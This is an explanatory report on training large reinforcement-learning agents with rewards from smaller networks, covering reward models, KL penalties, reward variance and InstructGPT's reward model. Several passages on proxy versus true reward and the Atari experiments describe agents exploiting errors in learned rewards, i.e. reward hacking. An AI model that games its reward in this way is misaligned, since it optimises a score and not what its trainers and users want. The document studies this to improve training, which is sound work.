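# Using a smaller network to supply the reward for training a larger agent

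## How one network can reward another

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The rules of a board game supply this reward, but many tasks now given to neural networks, such as writing a useful summary, have no such rules, so engineers use a second network to produce the number. This reward network has to run on the agent's outputs throughout training, which gives engineers a strong incentive to keep it small. It often has far fewer parameters (adjustable weights) than the agent.

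### Learning from a number

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes a state, the room temperature, and picks an action, heater on or heater off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy starts out more or less random, the temperature swings, and over many attempts the actions that led to reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less:

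$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the policy is itself a neural network, "agent" and "policy" are two words for the same thing.

A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. The new state is the old text with the token added, so the action "is" turns "The color of the sky" into "The color of the sky is". The scheme still lacks a reward, and they argue that it has to be constructed from data. Most training also simplifies the scheme by treating the whole answer as one action, giving it one reward at the end, and setting γ to 1. A thousand-token answer then gets a single number, which doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it.

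The policy gradient turns that number into a change in the agent's weights, θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected return and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the agent gives to action a_t in state s_t. The gradient of that probability's logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The advantage, A_t, measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. The update makes the action more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward enters the formula only as a number, through A_t, so the formula is the same whether a game, a person or another network supplies the reward.

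A simple baseline is the average reward of the agent's other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the agent writes four answers, and one scores 1 while the other three score 0. The good answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each bad one gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four had scored 0, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the prompt. The two most common algorithms in this literature are variations on the same update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to estimate the baseline and limits how much one batch of data can change the probability of an action. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) omits the extra network and compares answers within a group, much as in the example.

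One turn of the training loop goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the agent writes an answer to it.
2. The reward network reads the prompt and the answer and outputs a score. It is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change.
3. A frozen copy of the agent, saved before training began, computes how probable the same answer would have been at the start.
4. The algorithm combines the score with the change in probability, works out the advantage and adjusts the agent's weights.

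The next turn starts with a slightly different agent. A run repeats this for thousands of batches or more, always using answers that the current agent has just written. The reward network stays fixed, so its errors persist. If it overrates some kind of answer in the first batch, it will still overrate that kind in the last, and by then the agent may have learned to write little else.

### From comparisons to scores

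The most common reward network for language models is a reward model, which learns from comparisons. People, or a strong language model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, because that is easier than giving each answer an absolute score. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were later used to train ChatGPT, made this procedure standard. The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added, which converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y.

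To get from scores to comparisons, trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so they imply a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, that means minimising the loss

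$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the answer that scored 2.0. It is 1.31 if the judge chose the other answer, which leads to a larger correction to the weights.

Only differences between scores matter here. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73%, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. This doesn't harm the agent's training, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt raises the baseline by the same amount, and the constant cancels out of the advantage.

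### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is what the trainers want from the agent, whether they can measure it directly or have to rely on the best judge available. The proxy reward is the score the agent trains on in its place. The two can differ. Suppose the thermometer used to compute the thermostat's reward hangs directly above the heater. The thermostat can then get full reward in a cold room, and more training will only make it better at doing so.

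With a reward model, a gap between proxy reward and true reward can arise in several ways. The people who compared the answers may not want what the eventual users want, and the reward model may have learned those people's choices imperfectly. Lambert distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An agent can earn high proxy reward on prompts it has never seen and still disappoint users, because the score measures something slightly different from what they want. Past a certain point, the true reward can fall while the proxy reward rises, which the literature calls overoptimisation.

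The usual precaution is to charge the agent for moving away from its starting point. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the current agent π_θ and the frozen starting copy π_ref:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the trained agent and the starting model is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For example, a starting model might give the only two possible answers to a prompt equally often. If the trained agent gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so the common name "KL distance" is imprecise,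 since a distance is the same in both directions. In the direction used here, the divergence is largest when the agent favors answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given. If the agent always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

The full objective is the expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

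The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the agent for moving away from its starting behavior. In the two-answer example, let the first answer earn a reward of 1 and the second 0. With β at 1, the objective is highest when the agent gives the first answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best share is above 99.99%. However, the penalty is the same for a nat of movement toward better answers as for a nat of movement toward exploiting an error in the reward model. Most training on human preferences still uses the penalty. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models, which train on answers that a program can check, now switch it off.

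### Where a small network's reward comes from

Distillation originally meant training a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Work on rewards uses the word for three different operations, and it is not always clear which one a paper is describing.

One way is compression, in which a small network learns to predict the judgements that a large model or a group of people made about many outputs. In *Thinking with DistilQwen*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to predict very large models' ratings of how verbose and how difficult a piece of step-by-step reasoning was, so that the very large models need not run during reinforcement learning. Reasoning loses reward according to how far its predicted rating falls outside a target interval. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, reasoning rated 0.5 loses nothing and reasoning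 rated 0.75 loses 0.15, before weighting.

Another is reading a reward out of a small model that has already been through reinforcement learning of its own. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, keep two checkpoints (saved copies) of the small model, one from before that training and one from after, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to whatever the larger agent writes:

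$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)$$

This log-ratio is the policy shift. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of log 2, about 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 gets −0.69. The reward is implicit because it comes entirely from output probabilities, with no separately trained scoring model. Each token gets its own score, whereas a reward model gives one number per answer. In an idealised case, the shift equals the reward that trained the small model, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) builds on the same signal but explicitly does not assume that a real training run reaches this ideal.

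The remaining operation goes the other way, from an existing reward model into the agent. An agent also has an implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio between its current and starting probabilities. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses a squared-error loss to train the agent so that differences in this implicit reward match differences in the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is zero when the agent's implicit rewards for them also differ by exactly 1. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward distillation" in this sense, for methods that learn from reward differences instead of preferences. The reward model can be much larger than the agent here, because it isn't needed after training.

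The two ways to make a small network reward a larger agent are compression and reading out, which the rest of this report covers. Fitting the agent's implicit reward to a reward model's scores comes up again only as a way to fix problems.

Besides a scalar reward model or a checkpoint log-ratio, a reward network can be a learned verifier, a model that judges whether a final answer is correct. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) describes a typical division of labour. A 235-billion-parameter model judges answers while the training data is being prepared, when speed matters little, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier judges them during reinforcement learning, when every batch must wait for its scores. In this setup, a wrong answer in the required format still earns half the credit, so the agent has something to learn from early on. Where no single answer is correct, a judge can score an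 output against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model for this.

A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, whereas a reward model scores a completed answer. An already trained teacher's value function can still serve as a source of reward if the agent earns a bonus for moving to states to which the function assigns a higher value. This technique, called shaping, adds the bonus to the true reward and guides the agent before the true reward arrives. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) points out that a bonus built this way changes how the agent learns but not which solutions are best.

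"Smaller" means that the reward network has fewer parameters than the agent, not than the teacher it learned from. The reward models of Cai and colleagues are much smaller than their teachers, but they have 7 billion parameters, the same number as the agent they helped to train. The checkpoints of Feng and colleagues have 1.5 billion parameters each and reward agents of 1.7 to 7 billion. A smaller network is not always weaker, since one of these checkpoints was already better at competition mathematics than the 1.7-billion-parameter agent it went on to reward.

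## Finding out why a large agent does not learn

A large agent can go through a long training run without getting any better. Giving it a different reward helps only if the reward was the problem, so the trainers first need to find out what went wrong. There are four common causes:

| Cause | Typical sign | Can a reward network cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is too rare | Most groups of attempts contain no success | Sometimes, by ranking the failed attempts |
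| The reward barely distinguishes the agent's likely outputs | Answers to the same prompt get nearly equal scores | Yes, if its scores differ more and mostly rank answers correctly |
| Large networks are unstable in reinforcement learning | A smaller network learns from the same reward | No |
| Trial runs are too expensive to repeat | The trainers cannot try other settings or random seeds | No |

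Trainers can score a few thousand of the agent's answers before training starts to check whether the reward is rare or fails to distinguish between answers. Instability and high compute requirements are harder to diagnose, and both would persist with a perfect reward.

### When success is rare

Suppose an agent solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. With success rate p and groups of G attempts, the chance that a group contains no success is

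$$(1-p)^G = 0.999^8 \approx 0.992$$

In 99.2% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt scores 0, so the agent learns nothing from a method such as GRPO. A KL penalty would still change the agent, but only by pulling it back toward its starting point. A group would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of including at least one success.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run on 64,000 prompts, with eight attempts per prompt at each step, in which many prompts went unsolved for long stretches, especially with a weaker model. Its rule of thumb is that training stalls when G × p is far below 1 on most prompts; in the example above, G × p is 0.008. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also give no update, but *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats all-failed groups as the central problem,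 because in them the agent has not yet produced anything worth reinforcing.

The problem shrinks as the agent improves, but slowly. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that at a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight attempts still give no signal. The agent in that work rewrites questions for a search system, and in 18.34% of its groups every rewrite scored zero. The remedy was to reward partial success. Even if all eight rewrites fail to retrieve the answer, one may recover the key entity in the question, and the agent can learn from a reward that ranks it above a rewrite that does not.

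A reward network can do this ranking. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) adds a reward model's scores to the verdicts of a rule-based verifier. The scores can move an answer up or down only within limits set by the verdict, so they cannot overrule it. On mathematical reasoning benchmarks, the combination beat both the verifier alone and the reward model alone. However, the verifier also rejected many correct answers that did not satisfy its rules, and the reward model restored some of their credit. That part of the benefit had little to do with rare success.

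Other remedies leave the reward as it is and make success more common. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives the agent the beginning of a worked solution, or prefix, during training. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the average reward rose from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the longest prefix. *POPE* (2026) trains the agent on the same problems with and without a short prefix, so that what it learns with help can carry over to solving problems unaided. On two sets of competition problems from 2025, the agent's success rate on a single attempt was up to 58% after training, compared with 48% before.

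Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied an agent that never succeeds at its task. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint, which the model could not find. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, and so did three methods meant for harder problems, although all of them worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes each, where the model started at about 20% success.

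One of the failed methods resembles using a second network as the reward. It scores each step by how much it changes another model's chance of finishing the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helper models, which could solve the hard graph about 65% and 85% of the time. The helpers gave a non-zero signal for about 50% and 60% of steps, but the agent still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too poorly matched to the agent.

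Adding easier graphs to the training set worked without any change to the reward or the algorithm, but only when the easier graphs resembled the hard one. The agent learned to search from graphs with five branches of five nodes. From graphs with only two branches, it learned to try two branches and then guess, and from graphs with very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly. These results come from one model on one artificial task, and the two researchers had to write their own versions of several methods because no official code existed. Still, this is a clear case in which a second model provided a reward signal where there had been none, and the agent learned nothing useful from it.

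An agent that already succeeds sometimes has less to gain from extra reward. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared ordinary GRPO with a version that rewards each part of a solution. They estimated these rewards by sampling four continuations from several points in the solution and counting how many ended correctly. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained this way was 1.5 percentage points ahead, but the continuations made up 91% of the generated text. With equal token budgets, it got 50 updates while the agent trained with ordinary GRPO got 584, and it finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. A small network that scores finished text does not need these continuations, so it can use far less compute, but the test is still whether the agent is better for the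 same total compute.

Singh and colleagues did improve accuracy by training on prompts that the agent was predicted to solve about half the time. At equal token budgets, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter agent and by 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. When the success rate is exactly one half, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures.

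### When the reward hardly varies

A reward can arrive on every attempt and still teach very slowly. If a reward model scores every likely answer between 0.499 and 0.501, the agent has almost nothing to choose between. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem through the reward variance. For a prompt x and an agent π, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

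where r̄(x) is the agent's average reward on the prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn at random. For a reward of 1 or 0 it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of one half and about 0.001 at a success rate of 0.1%. Rare success is therefore an extreme case of low variance.

A reward model is usually graded by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, but if the answers are equally likely, the variance of the first set is 160,000 times larger.

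To see why this matters, take a simplified agent with one adjustable weight θ_y for each possible answer y, and let a softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities) convert the weights into the agent's choices. At the start of training, when the KL penalty has no effect yet, the expected reward J changes with each weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

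An answer changes the agent only if it is reasonably likely and its reward is far from the average. An excellent answer that the agent almost never gives has almost no effect, and the same is true of a common answer with a typical reward. The gradient has one component for each answer, equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Since a probability is never larger than 1, the squares of these components add up to at most the reward variance, so the size of the gradient is at most the square root of the variance.

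Razin and colleagues prove a related result for agents that write text token by token. Let t be the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount. Then

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is the starting agent's, averaged over the training prompts. The factor C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. If the variance drops a thousandfold, the minimum time rises tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. For the simplified agent with one weight per answer, the power is −1/2, and the same drop raises the minimum time about 32-fold.

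The hard part of the proof is showing that a slow start cannot soon give way to rapid progress. Razin and colleagues do this by showing that when the variance is low, the slope is small and changes slowly. The bound covers gains in both the true reward and the proxy reward. It gives only a minimum training time, so high variance allows fast learning but does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training uses gradients estimated from a few sampled answers.

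A perfectly accurate reward model, which ranks all answers correctly, can still train an agent arbitrarily slowly if its scores are very close together. A reward model that misranks almost every pair can train the agent quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others, provided that the agent already gives that answer sometimes. This second model would be a bad choice for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

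Second, a reward model that suits one agent can give another agent the same reward for almost every output. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to proofs by induction and −1 to everything else. For an agent that tries induction a third of the time, the reward variance is 0.89. For an equally capable agent that tries it once in a thousand attempts, the variance is 0.004, and the bound on training time is about six times higher. This difference won't show up in any ranking of reward models that doesn't take the agent into account.

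Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred, but it also enlarges the random error in the estimated gradient by the same factor as the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the pattern of results. GRPO already does something similar, because it usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. This division would largely undo a deliberate squeezing of accurate scores, and if the small differences between rewards are mostly noise, it amplifies that noise.

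### Variance and accuracy in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used a strong reward model called ArmoRM. The agent was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of comparisons that used the agent's own answers from all to none. A sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores divided by a thousand on half of the prompts, which did not change how it ranked the answers to any prompt. The five trained models started from the agent's own weights, so none was smaller than the agent, but the theorem does not depend on the size of the reward network.

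After normalisation to a common scale, the reward variance ranged from 0.63 for the model trained only on the agent's own answers down to 0.11 for the shrunken reward. The agent learned much more slowly from the shrunken reward than from less accurate reward models. Across the six rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better, with a correlation of 0.94.

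Six rewards are a small sample, and one of them was designed to make accuracy look unhelpful. In further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter agent, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy again correlated much better with the gain in most cases, at 0.73 to 0.89, but in one case the correlation was 0.29.

In the same experiments, during the first couple of epochs (roughly one pass through the prompts), an agent trained on a proxy reward gained more true reward than one trained on the true reward directly. The true reward's low variance, only 0.26, may explain this. With longer training the advantage disappeared, as the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could even fall. The "true" reward was itself a reward model, so the experiment does not show that a proxy can beat human judgement.

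Razin and colleagues then trained several agents on four publicly available reward models. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, with accuracy measured on the agent's own answers:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.419 | 72.0% | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.384 | 0.131 |
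| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.540 | 64.3% | 0.583 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced by far the largest gain in proxy reward, but the smallest gain in true reward. It changed the agent quickly, but only partly in the right direction. The most accurate model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, was not the best for training the agent either. It was the best for a 1-billion-parameter Llama agent, even though two of the other models score far higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models.

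Reward variance affects how quickly the agent learns, while accuracy affects what it learns to do. Trainers can estimate both before training starts. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten answers each, which takes little compute compared with training, though measuring accuracy also requires a trusted judge to rank the answers.

A reward can do harm if its weight is too high, even when it pushes the agent in the right direction. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues gave their reward for partial solutions a high weight. The part of the update from this reward stayed almost perfectly aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. Yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, and the agent's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a low weight.

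### A learned reward that beat the game's score

An older experiment shows what a learned reward can add when the true reward is rare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward network learned from about 5,500 of these comparisons per game, and the agent trained on its output. In parallel runs, a program replaced the people and always chose the clip that earned more points.

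In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Christiano and colleagues explain that people tended to reward any progress toward passing, which in effect shaped the reward. The runs with the program support this account. They used the same kind of reward network with labels based only on the score, and the agent again struggled to learn the game, so the benefit came from what the people knew.

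This was one run on one game, and with the learned reward the agent only reached about the level that DQN, a different learning algorithm, reaches from the score alone. Results in the other games were less favourable. Training on the program's comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the score in Beam Rider and Pong, but did worse in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. In Q*bert they did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

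On simulated robots, a learned reward sometimes helped without using any human knowledge. With 1,400 comparisons made by the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to reward any movement that usually comes before high reward, which would spread the signal over more of the agent's actions.

In Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward network, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The network gave the agent plenty of signal but had learned only the defensive half of the game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations to the comparisons and covered nine games. Their agents clearly surpassed human players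 in two of them without using the score, but in some cases exploited errors in the learned reward.

### When the network itself is the problem

For years, larger networks often did worse in reinforcement learning even with a good reward. Ota, Jha and Kanezaki studied this on simulated robots in *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When they trained a four-legged robot with SAC, a common algorithm, adding layers to the network made the agent worse, but widening the layers helped. They traced the difference to the training loss, which varied sharply and irregularly with the weights in deep networks but much more smoothly in wide ones.

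Ota and colleagues combined three changes to train large networks successfully. A separate part of the network learned to predict the robot's next state, which gave the agent useful features without relying on reward. Extra connections passed each layer's output to all later layers. Many copies of the simulation ran in parallel to supply fresh experience. The best average return rose from 5,953 to 14,021 for the four-legged robot and from 6,093 to 14,858 for a simulated humanoid, but a simple one-legged robot barely benefited.

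Removing the prediction task and training the whole network on reward alone sharply reduced performance. This is a reason to doubt that a reward network can fix instability, because it replaces one number per step with another, and a large untrained network also needs a richer source of information.

The blog post *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* reviews two DeepMind agents from January 2023. In DreamerV3, about 90% of the parameters belong to a world model, which learns to reconstruct what the agent observes. Versions ranged from 8 million to 200 million parameters, and the larger ones learned faster and reached higher scores. AdA, which plays games in a simulated 3D world, had up to 533 million parameters, 265 million of them in its main component. It learned essentially nothing when trained from scratch at that size, but learned well when it also imitated a small agent that the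 researchers had trained first.

AdA is the closest example in this evidence of a small network fixing instability, but the small agent provided actions to copy, not a reward. A reward gives less guidance than imitation because it only rates the chosen action instead of specifying which action to take at every step. Language models mostly avoid the problem because they have learned from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. According to the same post, larger language models generally do better when trained on human feedback. If one fails to improve, the reward is a more likely cause than its size.

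### When nobody can afford a second run

Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed and the settings, so a single failed run proves little. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25, which made repetition easy. Singh and colleagues needed 1,668 runs to measure effects of a point or two reliably. They could do that many because their largest agent had 4 billion parameters and a run took less than one GPU-hour on average. They also found that plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of their best prompt selection. Without repeated runs, trainers can easily credit a new reward with a gain that a better setting would also have produced.

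A reward network does not reduce the compute needed to run the agent, and it requires compute of its own. Trainers can instead experiment on a small model, which takes less compute, and they save more if they can reuse what it learned to train the large one. But experiments on the small model may lead them to choose the wrong reward, because a reward that gives clearly different scores to the small model's answers can give nearly equal scores to a larger agent's different answers. Trainers should therefore measure the reward variance again on the large agent's answers before starting the compute-intensive run.

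## Building a small reward model

When the reward is what holds an agent back and no program can compute a better one, trainers can build a reward model from comparisons. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the reward model's size and the network it starts from.
2. Collect comparisons between answers that the agent itself has written.
3. Train the reward model to predict the comparisons.
4. Normalise its scores.
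5. Test it on comparisons that it has not seen.
6. Freeze its weights and start training the agent.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project followed this procedure with a reward model about one twenty-ninth the size of its largest agent. Later work has kept most of the steps but reconsidered how large the reward model should be.

### How OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it often failed to do what users asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI addressed this by hiring about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to imitate these answers, and used the resulting models as the starting agents.

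OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three agents. It was more than four times as large as the smallest agent. The team also considered reward models with 175 billion parameters, which could reach a lower validation loss, meaning that they predicted unseen comparisons better. However, their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for the value function, another network that PPO needs, and they would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The 6-billion-parameter models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, produced equally strong agents.

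The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had already been trained on public language datasets, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. The choice of starting network was mostly a historical accident, and starting from plain GPT-3 or the model trained on demonstrations worked about as well.

To collect comparisons, OpenAI showed the contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from the models trained on demonstrations, and some came from agents already in reinforcement learning, so the reward model learned from the kind of text it would later score. Training on such text also tends to raise the reward variance on the agent's answers.

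The first attempt at training went wrong. The team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons, so the network could adjust its weights to the same answer eight times. The team fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from one ranking together and averaging their losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(c,r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

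The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, where y_c is the answer the contractor placed higher and y_r is the one placed lower. The network now processes each answer once and gets one update for the whole ranking. This took much less compute and gave much better accuracy on unseen comparisons.

Each batch held 64 prompts, which gave up to 2,304 comparisons, excluding ties. The learning rate started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a tenth of that by the end. Changing the rate by up to 50% made little difference. The number of epochs mattered far more. The team stopped after one because further passes quickly made the reward model worse on unseen comparisons.

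Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an answer above the average demonstration. The shift does not affect the agent's training, but the spread of the scores does. If one reward model's scores are ten times as widely spread as another's, the same KL coefficient β restrains the agent only a tenth as much. Anyone who replaces the reward model therefore needs to rescale the scores or choose a new β.

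Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy. Two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, and if contractors judge independently, this agreement rate limits how accurate any reward model can be. The limit is about 73% if some pairs had an obvious winner and the rest were coin flips, and about 84% if every pair was equally contested. A larger reward model could therefore have improved on the 72.4% by at most 11 or 12 points, and possibly not at all.

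OpenAI then froze the reward model and trained each agent with PPO on 256,000 answers, with β = 0.02. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT agent's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter agent's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of these gains came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning added more.

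### The value function and the memory bill

After each token, PPO's value function gives a new estimate of the reward still to come, and the changes in this estimate show which tokens deserve credit for the final score. If the agent is writing a summary, the estimate might be 0.8 until the agent writes a wrong date, and 0.3 afterwards. The change at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

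where V is the value function's estimate and r_t is any reward that arrives at that step. No reward arrives with the date and γ is 1, so δ_t is −0.5 and the wrong date becomes less likely, even if the rest of the summary is good. In practice, PPO's advantage also includes the changes at later tokens, with weights that shrink with distance.

InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model. Both networks read a prompt and a text and output one number, and at the end of an answer the two numbers should nearly match. The copy can therefore already judge finished answers fairly well, but it still has to learn to judge unfinished ones. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a value function that starts from an ordinary reward model needs 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate.

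A copy has the same size as the original, so when OpenAI chose the size of the reward model, it also chose the size of the value function. For the largest agent, the choice changed the total as follows:

| Network | Learns during the run? | Parameters with 6B scorers | Parameters with 175B scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | 175B | 175B |
| Frozen starting copy of the agent | No | 175B | 175B |
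| Reward model | No | 6B | 175B |
| Value function | Yes | 6B | 175B |
| Total | | 362B | 700B |

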